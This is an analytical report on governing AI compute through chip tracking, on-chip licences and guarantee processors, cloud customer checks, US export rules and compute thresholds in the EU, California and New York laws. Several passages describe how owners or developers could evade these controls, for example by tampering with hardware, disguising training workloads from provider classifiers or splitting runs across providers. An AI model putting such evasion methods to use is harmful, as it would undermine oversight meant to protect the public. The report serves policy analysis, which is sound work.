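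One politician's memory of a private conversation is weak evidence on its own, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. When Foster first described plans for a tracking bill, independent technical experts told Reuters that the necessary technology was readily available and much of it was already in Nvidia's chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* reports that two sources also told Reuters that Alphabet, Google's parent company, used something similar to track its own AI chips between data centres. Alphabet's system is a good test of the engineering but not of security, because Alphabet has no reason to falsify the locations of its own chips.

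On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It uses data from the servers and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Bloomberg described the announcement as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026).

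This decision is better evidence of feasibility than Foster's recollection, because a company would not normally make customers use a tool it believed could not work. The cost to customers also seems modest. Nvidia provides the tool free of charge, and in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin of the server supplier International Computer Concepts says he would gladly adopt it if it helped customers in Malaysia get approval for chips. He worried more about the region's extra licensing rules, which also burden honest buyers.

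However, the tool's reach is still small. It covered just over 100,000 chips at the time of the announcement, about a fifth of Epoch AI's central estimate of the number smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start, which chips it would cover or what would happen to a company that refused. The tool relies on attestation, which, according to Voltgrid News, works only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, not on the H100 or H200.

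Smugglers can avoid a location check even more simply by not responding to it. Officials will suspect a chip that doesn't respond only if they know it exists and should respond. IAPS therefore recommends combining location checks with a central, official registry of who holds which AI chips and where. Officials could then investigate chips that never responded, stopped responding or suddenly began responding more slowly. A registry might have exposed the unexplained gap in Megaspeed's inventory much earlier, because thousands of chips would have failed to respond.

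Pings and a registry could also help with oversight of AI development inside a country. If 29,000 H100s reported from the same small area, officials would know that somebody there had enough hardware for a 10^26-operation run in 100 days, but not what the chips were calculating or for whom. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes this objection with the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be serving an American company's customers in the region or helping to train models in a cluster run by a middleman linked to China. The article goes too far in concluding that tracking is not feasible at scale, but it is right that location reveals little about use.

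### Licences, link limits and guarantee processors

A ping-based system reports a problem but leaves the chip running. IAPS suggests going further with "region locking", which would disable a chip or some of its abilities when nobody can verify its location. According to Bot Mutiny, Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a valid licence before they could connect.

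Mobile networks already do something like this. Every phone has a unique number, and the network can refuse to connect a phone whose number is on a list of stolen phones. But a phone is of little use without a network, whereas AI chips in a private data centre can work together without any outside company, so the refusal has to come from the chip itself.

Ansari reviews 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and grades their maturity on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have a functional prototype or production system. "Near-term" ones still need engineering work, those that "require R&D" are plausible but lack a working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts. Ansari places hardware-embedded enforcement among the least mature.

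An operating licence is a renewable digital permit that could cover a limited time or number of operations. The licensing authority signs it with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature before accepting it. In a design by the researcher James Petrie, described by Ansari, thousands of small security blocks sit throughout the chip, each controlling some circuitry that the chip needs to work. Each block generates a random number for each licence, so the owner cannot reuse an old licence, and counts down an allowance as the chip computes. When the allowance runs out, the block switches its circuitry off.

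The blocks would take up little room. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would need fewer than 400 million, or about 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

Suppose each licence allowed 10^21 operations, which is about a month's work for an H100 at the efficiency assumed earlier. Training the 100-billion-parameter model from the first section would use up 6,000 licences. An authority that stopped issuing them could halt the training within about a month, without finding the data centre. It would also halt computing at any hospital or bank that depended on the same chips, because operations count against a licence whether they are for training or ordinary use.

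Today's hardware has only some of the necessary parts. The H100 contains counters that record its operations, memory use, power consumption and communication with other chips. A manufacturer could adapt them to enforce a maximum set by a licence, which Ansari considers the cheapest route. It is also the easiest to defeat, because the counters were designed for finding faults and owners can reach them through the firmware. Ansari rates on-chip metering as requiring R&D.

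Limits on the links between chips would make large clusters harder to build. A chip could work normally on its own but exchange data with other chips too slowly to take part in a big training run. A softer version of IAPS's region locking slows a chip's connections until its owner has shown that the work is legitimate.

Fixed limits of this kind have existed for years in the A800 and H800, but limits that an authority could lift or impose after the sale are still only a proposal. A limit on link speed can make a large training run slower and more awkward, but it no longer reliably prevents one. DeepSeek trained its models on H800s despite the limit, and low-communication training further reduces the need for fast links.

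Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, are the most ambitious of these designs. A second processor, the guarantee processor, sits beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. All instructions and data going to or from the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, so it can count operations accurately and check whether the chip is following a set of rules. "Flexible" means the parties could agree on new rules later without replacing the hardware. In principle, such a device could permit ordinary use while blocking a forbidden training run, which a simple off-switch cannot do.

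Nobody has built a version fit for governing AI. Inspecting everything that enters or leaves a fast chip may slow it down, and it is unclear from the published designs by how much. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists other open problems. The mechanism must not leak owners' commercial secrets and must work on clusters with very different layouts, and researchers still need to establish its cost and how long it would take to develop at scale.

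Ansari cites one estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to spread. If the companies had started in December 2026, the mechanisms would be widespread some time between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then, the dominance of a few chip companies, which makes it possible to impose a common design, may have weakened. Ansari considers this risk the main reason to begin the research early.

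### Keeping owners out of their own hardware

All of these mechanisms have to work inside a machine whose owner may want to defeat them. In 2021 Nvidia added a limiter to some of its graphics cards to slow down cryptocurrency mining, but it failed within about a year.

An attacker with physical access, such as the chip's owner, can open the casing, probe the circuits, disturb the power supply or record what passes along the wires. In 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the security company Synkhronix demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail. They built a device for less than $1,000 that records the traffic between a server's main processor and its memory, and used it to extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's secure enclaves. In some cases these included the keys that sign attestations, which let anyone who has them forge a statement that a machine is running approved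 software. The attack shows that an enclave can withstand remote hackers but still be broken by its owner, though it did not read a key stored inside an AI chip, which is a harder target.

Petrie's design has many blocks, so an attacker can't disable it at a single point, but the blocks are spread across the surface of the chip with no common enclosure to protect them. FlexHEG's single enclosure is easier to harden, but an attacker who breaks into it defeats the whole mechanism.

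Extracting a separate key from each chip by hand would be slow, and a developer would have to do it 1,740 times for the model in the earlier example. A firmware flaw is far more dangerous, because an attacker who finds one can use it on every chip of that type.

How strong the protection must be depends on who it is meant to stop. Ansari distinguishes companies, well-resourced groups and nation states. A company that could lose its reputation and export licence might not risk even a fairly easy attack. A state can pay for a specialist laboratory, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* treats protection against states as an unsolved problem.

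Ansari therefore argues for hardware that is tamper-evident instead of tamper-proof. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors use seals on nuclear equipment in a similar way. A determined country can break a seal, but the inspectors will see the damage when they return. This seems a realistic standard for data centres that governments have agreed to open to inspection. It does little about smuggled chips, because no inspector will return to check them.

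### Chips already sold

Chips already in data centres lack built-in licences and guarantee processors, and a software update can't add new circuits. Location checks are easier to add later. IAPS believes a ping system probably needs no new hardware. The owner still has to install the software, though, and the chip needs a key that can be kept secret.

Older chips without these mechanisms will become less important over time. If the computing power of the chips sold each quarter kept growing about 2.5-fold a year, and every new chip had the mechanisms from some date on, the older chips would hold about 2.6% of the world's AI computing power four years later.

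They could still do everything they can do now. By Epoch AI's central estimate, the hardware smuggled into China by the end of 2025 would be enough for 22 simultaneous 100-day runs of 10^26 operations, if someone could gather it all.

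## Can cloud providers check who uses AI computing power?

Cloud providers know how many chips each customer rents and for how long, and they can usually work out roughly what the chips are doing. They have a harder time finding out who is really behind an account. US law only recently began requiring them to try, and only for customers linked to China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

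A cloud provider deals with whoever is using its chips, and can cut off one customer without disrupting the others. Rules for providers could therefore be much more precise than rules on hardware, such as export licences, which determine who may own a chip, or ping-based location checks, which show roughly where it is.

### Four jobs for a provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies running large AI data centres take on four jobs. They would protect the models and data on their machines from theft, record how much computing power each customer uses, verify what customers tell them about their identity and work, and slow or cut off customers who break the rules.

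Banks already run similar checks on their customers. Governments require them to identify customers, keep records, report suspicious payments and freeze accounts. Regulators would have far fewer cloud providers to supervise than banks, because few companies can host a frontier training run.

Suppose the law required developers to notify the government before a training run of more than 10^26 operations, and a customer asked to rent 29,000 H100s for 100 days. The provider would check who owned the company and ask for proof of the notification before giving it access to the cluster. If the customer said it was training several small models instead, the provider could compare that claim with the chips' activity. If the two didn't match, the provider would question the customer and then report it to the regulator, which might order the work to stop.

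Cloud providers can do some of this today, since they keep detailed records and routinely close accounts. Their security is decent against opportunistic thieves, but Heim and colleagues consider it almost certainly inadequate against government hackers. Providers also can't block a single model while leaving the customer's other work alone, because they would have to read the customer's code or data to do so.

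### What a provider can see without reading customer data

Heim and colleagues studied the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six of them. They found that providers already collect most of the useful information, for billing and maintenance.

| Information | What it reveals | How easily a customer can falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet address | Who the customer claims to be | Fairly easily |
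| Chips rented and hours of use | The most computation the customer could have done | Hardly at all |
| Power draw and traffic between servers | The rough type and size of the job | With difficulty, and at a cost in efficiency |
| Activity of the chips inside each server | The same, more precisely (only some providers collect this) | With difficulty, and at a cost in efficiency |
| Code, data and training settings | Which model the customer is training, and on what | Providers do not normally look |

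To verify customers' identities, the paper suggests that providers borrow "enhanced due diligence" from finance, where a bank may commission an intelligence report on a risky customer and its ultimate owners. This takes time and money, but a provider would need it only for the few customers who rent thousands of chips. Ordinary document checks are getting weaker, and by 2024 websites were offering AI-generated photos of plausible fake identity documents.

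Checking what customers do with the computing power is mostly a research problem. Secure enclaves might let a customer prove that it ran a certain safety test, or left certain data out of training, without revealing anything else. Nobody had fully validated such proofs in commercial use when the paper appeared. The TEE.fail attack is another reason for caution, especially where a developer owns the machines that generate proofs about its own work.

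### From chip-hours to FLOP

A bill shows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, which is enough for the chip-counting estimate from the first section.

A customer who rents 3,000 H100s for 50 days gets 3,000 × 50 × 24 = 3.6 million chip-hours. An H100 can do at most 989 trillion operations a second, or 3.56 × 10^18 an hour, so the customer can have done at most about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. A more likely figure is 5.1 × 10^24, which assumes the chips ran at 40% of their peak.

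The upper limit is more useful to a regulator because the provider can calculate it without guessing how efficiently the customer used the chips. An H100 runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the limit rises to 2.6 × 10^25 if the customer uses 8-bit numbers. The provider can still rule out a run of 10^26 from the invoice alone, because the higher limit is only about a quarter of that.

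An invoice cannot show whether the customer trained one model, trained ten, or ran a chatbot. Providers can refine their estimate of a customer's workload with the chips' performance counters, the flow of data to memory, or power draw. Power draw is the least precise of these measures because it does not rise in proportion to the work done.

### Telling training from inference

A large training run has a recognisable pattern. Thousands of chips work at a high, fairly constant rate and exchange data at regular intervals, with little traffic to the outside world. During inference for the public, by contrast, requests and answers flow in and out constantly, the load rises and falls with demand, and many copies of the model can run on separate groups of chips.

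Software can learn these patterns. Researchers trained classifiers on a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs from a computing cluster at MIT, and the best classifier was 95% accurate at telling ten model designs apart. Heim and colleagues give good reasons not to expect the same accuracy on a commercial cloud. The researchers mostly produced the data by running jobs themselves, the jobs ran on only a few kinds of hardware, and none of them was disguised.

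Even a classifier that is 95% accurate would raise mostly false alarms if few jobs need reporting. Suppose a provider hosts 1,000 large jobs a year, of which 10 are training runs it should report. A classifier that is right 95% of the time about each kind would catch nine or ten of those runs, but it would also flag about 50 other jobs, so roughly five in six alarms would be false. That is tolerable if an alarm leads to a phone call, but not if it leads straight to a regulator or a shutdown. The paper sensibly combines classification with a declaration from the customer and a follow-up by staff.

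A customer could disguise training by leaving chips partly idle, using unusual number formats or generating fake traffic. All of these waste computing time, which matters when the bill is tens of millions of dollars. The added expense might not deter a government, or a company that would lose more if it were discovered.

The patterns also change. Developers now put much more computation into reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and learns from their scores. Generating the answers is inference, so this training looks less distinctive than the training runs of 2024. Providers would have to keep updating their classifiers, preferably with help from the developers they are checking.

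### What became of the first US rules

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 was the first serious US attempt to involve cloud providers. It called for developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, along with their security measures and safety-test results. Owners of very large clusters were to report their clusters' location and computing power, and cloud providers were to report foreign customers who trained models above the same threshold.

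The order counted a cluster as very large if it could perform more than 10^20 operations a second. That takes about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak, more than three times as many as a 10^26-operation run would need to finish in 100 days. A developer could therefore have used a cluster below this threshold for a run large enough to require reporting.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed know-your-customer rules to carry out the part about foreigners. US cloud providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer and its ultimate owners. The government could have ordered a provider to restrict an account, but only in response to malicious cyber activity. As Heim and colleagues point out, the rules would not have let the government stop a foreign customer from training a dangerous model, and the identity checks would not have covered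 American customers. The paper argues for including American customers who rent computing power at frontier scale.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before Commerce finalized the proposal. The identity checks were also based on a January 2021 order about cyberattacks, so the revocation did not by itself end them, but no final rule seems to have followed. A year after the revocation, according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), Congressman Gabe Amo complained that the United States had "no clear or consistent safeguards" against adversaries using American chips remotely.

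Know-your-customer duties then returned as a condition of buying chips. The January 2026 rule that allowed case-by-case H200 sales (Federal Register, 2026) requires buyers to run "rigorous" checks to prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. This duty applies only to buyers who seek a licence.

### Why renting a chip is not an export

US export law covers the transfer of hardware, software code and technical knowledge. When a company in Shanghai rents a server in Malaysia, it sends in its own code and data and gets back a trained model. The chip stays in Malaysia, and no controlled code or design reaches Shanghai.

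In a January 2009 advisory opinion, BIS concluded that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations. It confirmed this position in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Cloud companies have built their compliance systems around that reading for nearly twenty years, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. However, Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* refers to earlier BIS guidance that remote access could trigger "catch-all" controls, which require a licence because of what a customer intends to do.

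The opinion made sense when customers mostly used cloud computing for storage and ordinary software. But customers who train AI want chips for the computing they can do with them, so one who can rent 10,000 chips has little need to own any.

Chinese organisations have used this route at very different scales. Reuters reported in 2024 that Shenzhen University had paid about $28,000, through a Chinese intermediary, for an Amazon cloud account with access to A100 and H100 chips. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US prosecutors are investigating over suspected smuggling, supplied computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The smuggling allegation is separate from the rental business, which would have been legal on the usual reading of the rules if run honestly.

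IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* cites reports that China could be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, which would raise the country's access to advanced AI computing power by about 60% in 2026. This rented computing power would almost equal Epoch AI's central estimate for all the hardware smuggled in during 2024 and 2025. Both figures are estimates, but they suggest that a government worried about smuggling should also worry about renting.

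### The rule of November 2026

On November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed part of the gap with a rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Anyone who exports advanced chips, or passes them on abroad, needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule attaches this requirement to the chips without declaring that renting computing power is an export.

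"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers. Running for 100 days at the usual 40% of peak speed, these chips would perform about 2.6 × 10^24 operations. That is less than half of what the 100-billion-parameter model in the first section needs, so the limit is strict by the standards of frontier training.

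As with other chip controls, the duty continues after the first sale. If a data centre in Malaysia takes on Chinese customers two years later and crosses the threshold, it needs a licence then. Operators that were already serving such customers have 90 days from November 19 to get one or "face future export restrictions". Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate their customers, including their indirect owners, so the rule imposes a know-your-customer duty on much of the world's market for rented computing power.

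It exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products for shoppers or videos for social media users. A Chinese social media company can thus rent a big cluster abroad to rank videos, but its supplier needs a licence if the company wants to train a chatbot there. The same chips can do both jobs, and both can involve long, steady training runs, so telling them apart would require the classifiers described above to make finer distinctions than training versus inference.

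The rule also seems to leave out chips that never leave the United States, because it applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries. It would not obviously cover a Chinese company renting from a data centre in Virginia. The rule contains what Morrison Foerster call "significant but contestable" assertions about whether some earlier rentals were legal. Those assertions may end up in court. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027.

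### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been working on a firmer legal basis for such rules. The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to the export control statute, alongside exports and re-exports, so that BIS could regulate the rental itself. The Act would not itself ban any rentals. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate has not passed its version. The 2027 defence bill contains a related instruction to require licences.

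The two bills differ a good deal in scope. The House bill covers access by any foreign person, over any network connection, to any item subject to US export law, if the Commerce Secretary finds that using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The Senate bill, the U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act*, covers only items on BIS's Commerce Control List. It applies to "foreign persons of concern", meaning those from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and to "cloud infrastructure services", for which the Office of Senator McCormick (2025) gives servers, processors and storage as examples.

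Even the House bill's supporters sometimes confused the versions. In the floor debate in the Congressional Record, cosponsor Michael Baumgartner described the bill as aimed at users from those four countries. The text before the House had no such limit and let the Commerce Secretary choose the targets.

IAPS argue that the Senate's definition of cloud services is too narrow. The bill borrows a standard US classification with three levels but covers only the first, infrastructure as a service, in which the customer rents machines and runs its own software on them. With platform as a service, the provider manages the machines and the customer supplies code or data, for example to a ready-made training service. With software as a service, the customer uses a finished application such as a chatbot. A Chinese developer that could not rent bare servers might therefore train the same model on the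 same chips through a managed platform.

This criticism is convincing, and IAPS proposes a modest remedy: including platforms and explicitly naming services for training and running AI models. The House text appears to go further by covering finished software, which would give BIS clear authority over foreigners' access to American AI models as well as chips. IAPS does not oppose this but wants Congress to spell out the limits. It points out that the Commerce Department has already told Anthropic that it needs a licence to export two of its models, under powers that may not have been meant for remote use.

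A smaller proposal, the Cloud Security Act, which two congressmen introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). This would help providers that notice possible misuse and fear the legal consequences of reporting it, but would do nothing about providers that prefer not to look for it.

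### Resellers, subsidiaries and split work

These checks are easiest when a well-known company rents directly from a large provider, but much of the market is more complicated. A reseller may lease a few hundred servers from a data centre and rent them out by the hour. The data centre can measure how much the chips are used, but it deals only with the reseller. The reseller knows the user but may have no one to investigate shell companies. Shenzhen University got its account through this kind of intermediary.

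The November rule tries to deal with this by covering "indirect" access, and the 2024 proposal would have bound foreign resellers too. A government can at least impose duties on a reseller, whereas an open compute market may have no company to impose them on. But small firms may not check carefully, because each customer they turn away is a larger share of their income.

Checking a customer's ultimate parent catches a Chinese company that rents through a Singapore subsidiary. It works less well when a new Singapore firm with no Chinese parent on paper rents chips for a Chinese developer. That arrangement would still be illegal without a licence, because the rule covers computing power provided "to or for" a Chinese company, but the provider would have to discover it.

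Customers can also split their work. Money launderers break a large payment into small ones to stay under the reporting limit, and a developer could do the same with a training run in two ways:

- *One provider after another.* A developer trains for 20 days with one provider, saves the model, and carries on with the next. Spread over five providers, a run of 10^26 operations appears on each bill as 2 × 10^25. But each of the five would still see a customer renting 29,000 H100s at once. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to report the rate of computation as well as the total.
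- *Several providers at once.* Here both the rate and the total look small to each provider. The sites have to exchange updates, which shows up as regular outside traffic, though low-communication training reduces it.

Heim and colleagues argue that splitting computation across providers is impractical at the frontier. If a threshold is just above today's models and the next generation needs ten times as much computation, a developer would have to find more than ten large providers to stay below the threshold at each one, without attracting attention. This applies to a developer who wants to be far ahead, but one content with a model slightly over the threshold needs only two providers.

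The November threshold is easier to get around in this way because it is much lower. It applies to the combined computing power of "linked" data centres, which share resources and balance their work as one. A developer who needs 1,740 H100s could rent 580 from each of three unrelated companies. It is unclear whether the developer's own training software would make those sites "linked", and the three companies might not know about each other.

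Providers could solve this by sharing records, but they are reluctant to show competitors who their customers are, and regulators might suspect collusion. Heim and colleagues propose a system for sharing the information in protected form. More simply, each provider could report its largest customers to one agency, which could then notice when the same name or hidden owner appears in several providers' reports.

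These checks don't work when a developer is its own cloud provider. Google trains its models in its own data centres, and several other leading developers own theirs or have close financial ties to the company that does. The developer and the provider then both gain from rapid progress and from a favourable report. For much of frontier AI, a regulator would therefore have to do the checking itself. Heim and colleagues recommend direct inspections, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps licences for the data centres.

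### Privacy and cost

Critics mainly said the 2024 proposal was too broad. It covered every foreign cloud customer, including someone renting a single small server. A US advisory committee on telecommunications objected that such checks would do little against cyberattacks and would harm privacy and American providers' competitiveness.

Heim and colleagues reply that providers would check only the few companies that rent enough chips to train a frontier model. Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protect people much more than companies. Providers could also keep the detailed records themselves and hand them over only when they suspected a violation or received a warrant. This largely answers the objection about individuals.

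Foreign companies with valuable secrets have less reason to feel reassured. In 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to give it access to more than 42,000 accounts. Chinese law obliges companies to assist the country's intelligence services. The European Court of Justice has twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States because they did not protect Europeans well enough. One compromise in the paper would let providers report a customer to the customer's own government, if that government is an ally. It would then pass on an agreed part of the information.

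Cost is a weaker objection for large customers, since providers already collect most of the data. If the 3.6 million chip-hours in the earlier example cost $2 each, the bill would be $7.2 million, and a thorough $50,000 investigation of the customer would add about 0.7%. For a customer spending $10,000, the same investigation would cost five times the bill, which is a good argument for a threshold. Small providers would also have to pay for staff and software before they had many large customers to spread the cost over, which could push business towards the biggest clouds. Heim and colleagues suggest shared tools and standards to keep the burden down.

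Customers may also move to a country with weaker oversight. The paper proposes a "club" of countries that sells advanced chips only to places with adequate oversight. The November rule is a rougher, American version of this idea. BIS is watching for countries that tolerate evasion and may restrict their access to chips or their exports to the United States. For now, that is a serious threat to Malaysia or Singapore, whose data centres depend on Nvidia.

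## Does the amount of training computation show which models need oversight?

A cloud provider can give a regulator a fairly good estimate of how many operations a customer has bought. The estimate is useful only if it is a good guide to what the finished model can do. Several laws are based on the assumption that it is, but by late 2026 a developer could build a frontier model using too little training computation for the American laws to cover it.

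### A number developers know in advance

Ideally, regulators would decide which models to oversee by what the models can do. But nobody can test a model before it exists, and later test results depend on which tests the evaluators choose and how much effort they put in. A compute threshold avoids both problems. A developer planning a model with 500 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens can multiply the two numbers together and then by 6 to calculate that training will take 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The developer knows this before training starts, which gives the regulator time to prepare. A small firm can be equally sure that the rules don't apply to it.

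Some laws set computation thresholds that can apply before a model has finished training. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in the text published by the New York State Senate, covers a developer that "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass its threshold.

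Computation is still only a stand-in for ability. It was a good one while developers improved their models mainly by making training runs larger.

### Three laws and two thresholds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has the same threshold as the RAISE Act. The EU's threshold is a tenth of that.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
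| Threshold | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| What counts | All work meant to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data | The original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification | As in California |
| Duties above the threshold | Notify the Commission, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Publish a report on each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents | As in California, with 72 hours to report an incident |
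| Extra duties if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | No revenue test | Publish a safety framework, send the state assessments of catastrophic risk | Register with the state, publish a safety framework |
| Status in December 2026 | Duties in force since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 under the Act's timetable | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

The threshold has a different legal effect in the EU than in the two American states. In the EU, as Ansari explains, passing 10^25 operations creates a presumption that a model has "high impact capabilities". The developer can try to rebut it, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities or its number of users. In the two states, the threshold is part of the definition of a "frontier model", so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations does not qualify, regardless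 of its abilities.

Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) confirms that the Californian total includes training after the original run. Both states count integer as well as floating-point operations, so a developer cannot lower its total by switching to integer arithmetic. Most of the demanding duties apply only to large companies. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main duties, two of which, the safety framework and the risk assessments, apply only above the revenue limit.

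The first text of New York's RAISE Act, in a copy on the legal site Counsel Stack, required a training cost of more than $100 million as well as 10^26 operations. It also covered some models made by distilling a frontier model, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. The governor negotiated changes and signed them on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amended Act no longer contains the clause on distillation. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* describes the changes as an effort to align the Act with California's.

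New York opened its registration portal on November 10, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A week later, the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported both steps. Illinois has a similar law, with definitions that Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls "materially identical". Any weakness in the 10^26 figure therefore affects three states.

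### Frontier models below the threshold

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of these models had advanced the frontier, which revealed a weakness in using training computation to identify the models that need oversight. Public estimates of Claude's training computation had typically been too high, so outsiders would have had trouble guessing which models the law covered.

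This does not exempt Anthropic from the state rules, which apply to anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model. One model above the threshold makes its maker a frontier developer, and Kaplan wrote only about "most" Claude models.

But several duties depend on the model as well as the company. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report before releasing a new *frontier model*. Its definition of a critical safety incident also refers to frontier models, such as when loss of control over one injures somebody. If Anthropic released a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, it would not have to publish the report, even if no other model on the market was as capable.

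The legal total can also be higher than the figure a developer would naturally quote. Suppose a company spends 7 × 10^25 operations on a base model and another 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. Neither stage passes the threshold alone, but the total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes the result a frontier model. If the company later builds a new version on the same base, the original 7 × 10^25 counts again. Researchers may well count computation differently, so Kaplan's statement is not enough to determine the legal status of any particular Claude model.

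The total does not seem to include experiments. A company can use far more than 10^26 operations on thousands of small experiments to find a more efficient method, then train the model it sells with fewer. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A large computing budget therefore remains a good sign of a leading developer, even when the final training run is modest.

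California's legislature partly foresaw the problem. It warned in its findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that models from smaller companies or "behind the frontier" may one day pose catastrophic risks and require new legislation. It did not mention frontier models that need less computation than the law assumes.

### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training computation, for instance with better data or a more efficient model design. To measure this, Epoch AI combines scores on many tests into one index of capability, then separates the gains due to more computation from those due to better software. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

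At that rate, a given ability gets cheap quickly. The last column assumes H100s running at 40% of their peak, as before.

| Years later | Operations for the same ability | H100s needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4,800 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 800 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 130 |

The model would drop below even the EU's threshold after about 15 months. After two years, its developer would need only slightly more than 760 chips, the number at which the November 2026 rule on Chinese cloud customers begins to apply.

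The sixfold figure is uncertain. At threefold a year, the two-year total would be 1.1 × 10^25, just above the EU's threshold. But the true figure could also be higher than sixfold. If outsiders have overestimated the computation behind recent models, as Kaplan wrote they had for Claude, better algorithms account for more of the progress than they thought.

This would matter little for frontier models if leading developers always used the computation they saved to train bigger ones. Sastry and colleagues relied on developers tending to do so when they argued that the most capable models would still need the most compute. That tendency may hold over the long run, but Kaplan's disclosure shows that not every frontier model in 2026 used more than 10^26 operations in training.

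### Distillation

A developer can also make a model more capable by using a stronger model that somebody else paid to train. The stronger model, or teacher, generates answers to many questions, often with its reasoning, and the developer trains a smaller student model to imitate them.

Suppose a teacher model uses 200 billion parameters for each token and generates 100 billion tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes 4 × 10^22 operations. Training a student model with 30 billion parameters on that text takes another 1.8 × 10^22. The total is less than a thousandth of 10^26, excluding the student's initial training. Training the teacher may have taken 10^26 operations, but those do not count towards the student's total.

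The EU does count the operations that generate synthetic data. In this example that adds almost nothing, because most of the computation goes into training the teacher. New York's abandoned clause was better in principle, because it was based on where a model's abilities came from. It would have been hard to enforce against developers who secretly collected a teacher's answers, but it would have covered companies that openly distil their own largest models.

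### Reinforcement learning

All three laws count reinforcement learning towards the total, but it can improve a model far more than its share of the total suggests.

The 100-billion-parameter model described earlier needed 6 × 10^24 operations for its basic training. If its developer then has it write 64 answers to each of a million problems, at 10,000 tokens an answer, it generates 640 billion tokens. Generating them takes about 1.3 × 10^23 operations, and training on them takes about 3.8 × 10^23. Together, these steps add less than 9% to the model's total computation.

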